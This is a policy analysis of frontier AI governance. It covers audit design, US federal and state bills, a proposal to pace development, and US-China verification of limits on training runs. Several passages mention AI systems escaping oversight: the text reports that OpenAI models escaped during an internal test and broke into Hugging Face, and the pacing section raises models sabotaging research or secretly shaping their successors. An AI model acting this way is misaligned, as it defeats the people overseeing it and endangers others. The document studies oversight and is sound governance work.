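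The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade if the people doing the checks began to collude with auditors, and that other industries may differ. But the conflict of interest also arises outside Gujarat. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

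### What this implies for auditing frontier AI

The White House accord requires each of its six signatories to engage an outside auditor, which suggests that each company will choose and probably pay its own. That arrangement failed in Gujarat. A public body could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder with frontier AI, because few organisations can evaluate the strongest models and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Auditors might also need to be banned from selling other services to developers, because they could otherwise be lenient in the hope of getting consulting work later.

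Someone would then have to check the auditors. Suppose an audit firm expects a favorable report to bring it $1 million in future business, and an independent check has a one in five chance of exposing a false report. The firm has a financial reason to be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $5 million. If the developer has no say in who audits it next, the firm has much less to gain from lying, and a smaller penalty would deter it.

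Independent checks work well for pollution because two laboratories can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. They are harder to apply to AI because competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. One solution could come from a contract proposed by the economist David Rahman, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A public body could have a developer plant a known fault in a test model or its safety records and see whether the auditor finds it.

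An auditor can only report on what it sees. Factories in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution-control equipment on the day. A developer with similar notice could show auditors a more cautious version of its model than the one its own staff use. Auditors therefore need to choose their own tests and see the models in internal use, preferably without warning. The embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed would have much of this access. But evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views, which is a reason to rotate them.

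Good access does not help if the audit measures the wrong thing. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community that chooses between an AI that seeks approval and one that audits its own actions for likely harm. If the audit's priorities differ too much from the community's, the self-auditing AI can leave people worse off, and once everyone has adopted it, they do not switch back. The public should therefore have some say in what auditors look for.

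A full audit report may describe security holes or reveal how far ahead a company is, so there are good reasons not to publish all of it. A regulator could receive the full report, while the public gets the verdict, the list of tests and a note of any access the developer refused. Alalawi and colleagues also suggest a register of models, so that users can tell which evaluation applies to which system, and want evaluators to announce their tests in advance. If the regulator also published how well each auditor did in independent checks, buyers would have something like the information about reputation that conditional trust requires.

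An honest report is useful only if whoever receives it can act on it. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator could shut off their power and water, as it had done to about one in ten of the factories in the year before the trial. Under the accord, the report goes to a committee of the developer's own board.

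## Would a national authority with binding powers stabilise the field?

A national authority could respond to a failed audit by fining the developer or ordering it to stop using the model. The European Commission has had such powers since August 2026. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that rely mostly on disclosure, while the federal government works mainly through voluntary agreements. Members of Congress and some developers have proposed giving the federal government power to block a dangerous model. They disagree about who should test models and whether state laws should remain in force.

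### The argument for one authority

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, any penalty greater than 1 removes the temptation to race. Rivals struggle to impose such a penalty on each other, and antitrust law makes it risky to try. A government can impose one by law, but a developer will consider its chances of getting caught. The penalty must exceed 2 if the authority detects half of all breaches, and 10 if it detects only a tenth.

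A penalty that deters a small company may mean little to a large one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes her FRONTIER Act, a July bill that would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each breach of most of its rules. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could treat such a fine as an ordinary expense. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company that would be $1.5 billion, about four times the maximum American fine for one breach lasting a year. If a developer disobeyed an emergency order, the FRONTIER Act would raise the fine to $10 million a day and make a willful breach a crime, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

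A law can also keep careful developers from losing ground to rivals. A company that tests for an extra month on its own falls a month behind, but if every company has to spend that month testing, the order of release stays the same. A law can bind companies founded later too, which would help an arrangement survive a new entrant.

But a law reaches newcomers only if they fall within its definitions. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires a published safety framework and a yearly audit only from developers that, over three years, have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would escape both requirements, though it would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders. The Act would let officials raise the thresholds, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to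 lower them. Officials might need to lower them if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

A single authority could also see what is happening at every developer. If five companies each have one unexplained failure in a year, each may dismiss its own as a fluke, but an authority that receives all five reports may notice a pattern. The authority could keep each company's progress secret from the others, so that the leading company would not find out that a rival was close behind and cut its precautions in response.

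### How one authority can fail

A regulator may know too little to use its powers well. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, raises two versions of this objection. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei writes that these objections persuaded Anthropic to support only disclosure rules at first. He thinks the main risks are now clear enough for the government to require tests for them and block models that fail, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft.

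An authority needs enough staff to apply even a well-designed law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, must test each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose developers release 30 models a year, each test takes one team six weeks, and CAISI has three teams. It could finish only 26 tests a year, so at least four models would be released without a complete test, and more if several arrived at once. A developer might then gain more by releasing its model when CAISI was busy than by making it safer.

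An authority's policy can also change with the government. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A law is harder to undo than an order, but each president still chooses the officials who apply it. If developers expect the next administration to be more lenient, they have a reason to wait for it rather than abandon a risky project.

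A president could also block a company's models because it had criticised the administration. Amodei therefore wants to limit the blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would accelerate these dangers, with protections against political favouritism. However, denying the government a formal power may not prevent informal pressure, which is harder for a company to challenge in court than a written order. In July, Representative Ted Lieu pointed to recent White House clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. He wanted the government to have a clear legal process for shutting down dangerous models.

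Companies can steer the regulator meant to restrain them, a problem known as capture, and this is hard to prevent when they employ most of the experts. Anthropic published its own proposal for testing frontier models in June and promised substantial money to promote it, and Meta's chief executive drafted the first version of the White House accord. Such proposals can still be good, since developers know things that legislators need to know, but outsiders have reason to check whose costs a rule raises. In September, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent the Senate a letter asking it to let the government, "not AI companies", set the standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). This would help only if the government had enough experts of its own to write them.

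Even a competent and independent authority will make mistakes, and a mistake by the only authority affects every developer. If its required test misses a way that models deceive users, every developer's models may pass and share the same weakness. If it wrongly decides that a useful kind of model is too dangerous, no developer in the country can show that it was mistaken.

### Several authorities instead of one

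The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied systems in which several authorities share the work. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren called such systems polycentric, meaning that they have many formally independent centres of decision-making. American cities typically had dozens of overlapping local governments, which reformers considered wasteful and wanted to merge. Ostrom and his colleagues replied that different public services work best at different scales, and that separate governments can work together through contracts, competition and shared ways of settling disputes.

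Elinor Ostrom tested the reformers' view by studying the police. In her Nobel lecture, she recalls that she and her colleagues found no large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across several measures. Departments in the same metropolitan area also rarely duplicated each other's work. However, specialised services such as crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale.

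A bad police department mostly harms its own town, while a frontier AI model released under one state's lax rules can cause damage everywhere. The Ostroms' evidence on policing is therefore a better argument for having several evaluators than for letting each state decide alone how much danger is acceptable.

The value of having several authorities also depends on how they combine their decisions. Suppose each authority passes 10 percent of dangerous models and blocks 10 percent of safe ones, and errs independently of the others.

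| Who decides | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10% | 10% |
| Three, and any one can block | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three, and all must agree to block | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three, by majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Giving each authority a veto is sensible if a dangerous release would be catastrophic and a delay only expensive. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error. But if all three authorities rely on the same test, or on results supplied by the developer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and most of the improvement the table shows over a single authority will disappear.

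Overlapping authorities can also keep the public protected when the government changes. If a new president stops enforcing federal law, a state attorney general can still sue. However, developers face more paperwork and possibly conflicting rules, which burden small companies more than large ones. A compromise would be one national standard and emergency power, but several independent evaluators and enforcers.

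### What governments can already do

The EU has the strongest authority in operation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

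These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models for all 27 member states, so the EU already has something close to a single authority.

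The European Commission's power comes from controlling access to a large market, so it has less influence over models before they reach that market. It could not easily stop an American company from training a model in Texas and using it there to build the next one. A developer could also release its strongest model elsewhere first. The EU rules are therefore better suited to making products safer than to slowing a race between companies in their internal development.

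The American states rely more on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a frontier bill, SB 315, in 2026. These laws cover the same few companies and many of the same risks, so overlap has probably been less of a burden than people who warn of 50 conflicting laws suggest.

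In June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

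On 29 September, the White House announced another order on AI, along with the voluntary accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A task force of administration officials adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) writes in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

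The task force can bring companies together, as it did on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord, and it can recommend policies. But it can't compel anyone, because a president can't use an executive order to create new fines or licences for private companies unless Congress has already granted the power. The task force has 120 days to report, until around 12 February 2027, and the first deadlines under the accord will pass before then.

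### What the bills in Congress would change

Legislators have proposed several ways to give the government binding powers. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in the House. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as covering subjects from workforce training to international standards. The legal think tank LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with stronger federal powers and less power to override state laws would be an excellent first step. Trahan's FRONTIER Act followed in July.

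In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, have been negotiating a bill based on a duty of care. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Anthropic circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The table compares these last three proposals, and its details of Anthropic's bill come from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

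| Proposal | Who tests models | Who can stop a model | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Still in dispute | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
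| Anthropic's October bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

The proposals also differ in who sets the standard. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. A duty of care is more general and leaves officials and courts to decide what counts as reasonable. That makes it easier to apply to unforeseen dangers, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they were complying.

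The FRONTIER Act has its own vague standard. It would require the largest developers to hire a verifier to assess whether, given their precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very profitable model might pass that test while posing more danger than a less useful model could. The verifier would also have to decide how to weigh benefits to customers against harm to people who never used the model.

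The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic both rely on private evaluators for testing, but only the Act requires them to have a government licence. Under the Act, Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. Developers would still choose their own verifier, which creates the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government should do the testing first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. Senate negotiators have not settled the question. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, according to *Senate AI bill would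 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The proposals differ most in how quickly the government could act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order.

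Anthropic's bill would require the government to persuade a court before suspending a model. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each day. If the court takes 30 days to decide, there is a 26 percent chance that the disaster happens first. If it takes three days, which is possible in an emergency, the chance is 3 percent. But wrongly suspending a model that earns $10 billion a year for 45 days would cost its developer about $1.2 billion in sales. The FRONTIER Act accepts more wrongful suspensions to avoid disasters that happen while a court is deciding. That seems reasonable for catastrophic risks, provided the developer gets its hearing quickly.

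Anthropic's bill also seems weaker than what Amodei proposed in his June essay, which called for the government to authorize and inspect private evaluators. Anthropic might reply that the court requirement provides the protection against arbitrary decisions that Amodei had asked for. Safety advocates still thought the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the part that would override state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

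A power to block only releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover development and internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, might cover them too. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary the only federal official able to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Congress would have to choose between the two bills or risk two departments arguing over who is in charge during an emergency.

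Whether federal law should override state law is probably the hardest question to settle. The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Overriding state laws would give companies a single rule, but it would also remove a safeguard if a later administration refused to enforce that rule. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting state attorneys general enforce many of its requirements, though states could no longer set stricter standards.

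### What has happened to the bills

Without waiting for these negotiations, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. His earlier bill, from July, would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

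On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the later bill by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The failed request is therefore little evidence of whether a majority would support the bill.

The duty-of-care talks had stalled by the same day. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, so the committee could not take up the bill until the session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The clearest federal step since the election on 3 November has been the task force's December meeting, which set dates for voluntary measures. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will soon have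 to introduce them again.

The accord may have made a law seem less urgent to legislators who prefer voluntary measures. But it could also help supporters of a law, because the companies have now accepted in principle that outsiders should audit them. If some companies miss their deadlines, Congress will have a concrete reason to make the commitments binding.

### How a domestic speed limit might work

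Most of these bills would let the government stop a particular dangerous model but would not control how fast the whole industry moves. In August, the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed four ways to control the industry's pace. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with the simplest and moving to more demanding rules as the government becomes able to enforce them.

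The simplest measure is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those used only inside a company. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. An auditor would then only have to check that no other work was taking place. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

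The next option would limit the computing power available for research. A company might have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety work. If both percentages apply to the company's total, at most 5 percent remains for everything else, so a company that had used 50 percent to improve its models would have to cut that to 5 percent or less.

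Safety work is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues would avoid having to make this distinction by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety allocation. A company could still use the allocation to improve its models, but its rivals could copy what it learned. The government would also measure how quickly models were improving and adjust the percentages. It would keep some of the tests secret so that companies could not train for them.

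This rule would treat companies unequally. A company with ten times a rival's computing power could keep ten times as much for research, so the rule would do little to help the rival catch up. A research company with few customers might be unable to use 70 percent of its computing power to serve them. It would need an exemption or permission to rent out its spare capacity, and larger companies might exploit any exemption.

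Instead of allocations, a rule could let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A model completed in January could not help build its successor until October. Each round of AI systems improving other AI systems would take at least nine months, however capable the systems became. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor. But auditors would need to see which models the staff were using, and a developer might disguise research as ordinary programming.

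The last option would regulate risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety. They would also have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones that required ten times as much computing power, because these methods would lower their assessed risk.

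The example limit of 1 percent a month is much less cautious than it may sound. One company at that limit for a year would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies were at the limit and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 45 percent. The government would need to cap the industry's total risk and divide it among the companies, which would reopen the argument over who gets to move fastest.

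Lifland and colleagues think this last system is the best if the government runs it well, but admit that it is more vulnerable to malice or incompetence because risk estimates are subjective. A biased official could more easily invent a high risk estimate for a disfavoured company than falsify a record of its computing use. The cruder limits may therefore be better for an authority that is new or that the parties do not trust.

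Lifland and colleagues also argue that limiting American companies would slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. But a Chinese company could still narrow the gap through its own research, and the smaller the gap became, the harder it would be for an American government to keep the limit in place. They therefore want the domestic rules to become international as early as possible.

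## Can rival states keep a common agreement and check each other?

An international limit on the speed of AI development would need at least the United States and China to agree. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither agreed to restrict its own developers. Before accepting such restrictions, each would need to be confident that it could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

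### What the two governments want

The US government wants above all to stay ahead. When American executives called for pacing in September, Trump answered that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also argued for talks to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings.

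China wants fewer restrictions on its access to technology, and it suspects that American talk of safety is a way to keep it behind. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) described Beijing as trying to gain time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. According to TechRadar, Beijing dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion, since his essay also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

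A speed limit that applied equally to both countries would preserve the American lead. Like the weaker state in the model by Roussel and colleagues, China would be safer from a catastrophe but would give up its chance to overtake. It would probably want something in return, most obviously advanced chips. But the more chips the United States sold it, the smaller the American lead would become.

Before the American and Chinese leaders met in September, the London think tank Chatham House thought that neither government could accept an enforceable agreement for the time being. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has little reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

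### Would an American slowdown help China?

The United States spends more on AI than China does. Chatham House puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, while China's AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending. American export controls also restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips.

Trump argued that slowing down would let China catch up rapidly, according to TechRadar. That is most likely if Chinese developers continue at their present speed. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would also slow somewhat, but how much depends on how much they copy from American work.

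Suppose the American lead is eight months and US developers drop to half speed. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up in 16 months. If half of their progress depends on copying American work, they slow to three quarters of full speed and catch up in 32 months. Nobody knows how much of their progress depends on copying. The 32-month estimate is also too long, because a developer that has almost caught up has little left to copy, so the American slowdown holds it back less. Chinese reliance on American work is therefore a good reason to think that the United States could slow down briefly by itself without losing its lead, but it doesn't show that the United States could slow down for long.

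### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

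The channel could be useful even between governments that do not trust each other. If escaped AI agents like OpenAI's got into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick call could correct them. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify a call. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

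After the visit, China took a warmer tone, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

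Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that the United States had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China. The same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

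The most specific promise came out a day later, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer has weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. It also does nothing to slow the development of stronger models.

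### What other governments have asked for

On 21 September, two days before Xi's visit began, leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, issued a joint declaration with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, because other leaders could still sign.

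*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

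The signatories did not ask for a pause or a limit on the pace of AI development, and the word "explore" does not commit them to creating the institution. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration shows that many governments want outside checks on frontier AI, but most of the developers they want to check are in countries that have not signed.

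A smaller group made more detailed commitments in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers promised to have ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories promised to work on shared evaluation methods and early warnings. Again, neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, nor did any Chinese company.

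### When does cheating pay?

A state that has promised to limit AI development may be tempted to continue in secret. Let *G* be what it gains by cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *p* the probability of detection. Cheating does not pay when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, which gives *p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the chance of detection, *p*, must be at least 0.2, the level at which both sides of the inequality equal 8. If a larger prize raises *G* to 40, *p* must be at least 0.5.

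No court can fine the United States or China, so *L* depends on what the other country does in response. It could end its own restraint, cut off trade or impose sanctions. If that country is likely to do little, *L* may be only 10, and *p* must again reach one half even with the smaller prize. A government can therefore strengthen an agreement by improving detection or making its response more certain.

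The formula assumes that a state caught cheating gets nothing from it. If discovery comes after the state has secured its gain, it keeps *G* either way, and cheating has no expected net benefit only when *pL* ≥ *G*. In the first example, this raises the required probability of detection from 20 to 25 percent. If cheating gives the state a lead so large that the other side can no longer punish it, *L* is close to zero, and even certain detection does not deter cheating.

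Inspectors therefore have to detect a secret project before its gain is irreversible. Suppose the project needs six months to produce such a gain. Inspectors need about a 3.7 percent chance of finding it each month to have a 20 percent chance of finding it in time. If the project needs only two months, they need a 10.6 percent chance each month. AI systems that speed up AI research would also shorten the time inspectors have.

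False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose a state cheats in one year out of ten, and inspectors raise an alarm in 80 percent of the years when it cheats and 10 percent of the years when it doesn't. Only 47 percent of alarms would be correct. If either side resumed racing after any alarm, the agreement would probably end over a false one. The agreement would therefore need a way to investigate suspicions before anyone retaliates.

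### How could each side check?

In November, a group that includes researchers from the US and China discussed how to turn goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). A rule that models must be safe is a poor basis for an agreement, because the two sides could keep arguing about whether a model complied. A ban on training runs above a certain size is easier to check. The table roughly compares four ways to check it.

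| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips and data centres | Large stocks of chips or large sites that a country has not declared | Suppliers, locations and total computing power | Satellites can find big sites, but the two countries have no shared register of chips |
| On-site inspections | Extra chips, suspicious wiring and false declarations | Layout and security of the site, and perhaps code or weights | Routine for nuclear and chemical sites, untried between AI rivals |
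| Workload checks | Forbidden training on chips that inspectors can monitor | Possibly weights, training methods and customers' data | Mostly research and prototypes |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, false records and plans to cheat | Anything the person knows | Available now, but unreliable |

Chip accounting works because large training runs need a lot of specialised hardware. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month at 40 percent of their peak speed. A site of that size uses roughly 140 megawatts and is hard to hide. With 10,000 chips the run would take more than nine months, but the site would look much like any other data centre.

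Small errors in counting chips can still matter. If a country had two million such chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 20,000 could complete the run in under five months. Counting would be easier if the few firms that make most advanced chips reported their sales. But outsiders would find it harder to count the chips China makes for itself, and smugglers have already moved restricted Nvidia chips into China.

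Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips, and look at how cables connect them, since training usually needs faster links between chips than serving customers does. They could do much of this without seeing any code, but they would need workload checks to find out what the chips were computing.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for checking compliance with rules on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of every training run, and inspectors could use them to confirm that the declared runs would have produced those snapshots. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model would have snapshots it could not explain. Inspectors would also need to track chips, because the scheme can't detect training on chips they don't know about.

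The owner of the chips might tamper with the monitoring, and a state has far more resources to do that than a company. The monitored country may also fear that the other side will use the monitoring to spy on it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips designed for the Chinese market. Shih and colleagues therefore want research and development on verification that both countries can trust. The two sides would probably have to design and test the equipment together.

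Whistleblowers can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the secret nuclear site at Natanz. But Chinese employees who told foreigners about a hidden data centre would risk espionage charges, while Americans would have somewhat better protection. Whistleblowers would therefore expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating, so the United States would be unlikely to accept an agreement that relied on them.

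No single method has to be reliable. If three methods each have an 8 percent chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, at least one will catch it 22 percent of the time. That is enough in the example where *G* is 10 and *L* is 40. They would not fail independently if, say, all three depended on a list of sites that the cheating state had supplied.

### What could an international body do?

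Proposals for international AI bodies would give them very different amounts of power. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The framework in the Paris Declaration would make developers' tests more alike. The institution in the September declaration could also verify compliance. Two leading developers want something similar, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Other proposals would have states build frontier AI together. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive models.

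| Purpose of the body | What it could contribute | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Science | A shared estimate of the dangers | It can't make any state act on its findings |
| Standards | Tests whose results are comparable across countries | States can ignore them, or interpret them differently |
| Inspection | Evidence of whether each side is complying | It needs access that China refuses and the US has not offered |
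| Joint development | Shared control of at least one frontier project | It adds a competitor unless the leading countries join |

A scientific body is the easiest to create, and it could also help states coordinate. In the stag hunt, each side's choice depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and how dangerous it thinks the other side considers it. If American and Chinese scientists signed the same estimate of the danger, both beliefs would become more accurate. But a state that understands the danger may still want to win, so agreeing on the science alone doesn't remove the temptation to cheat.

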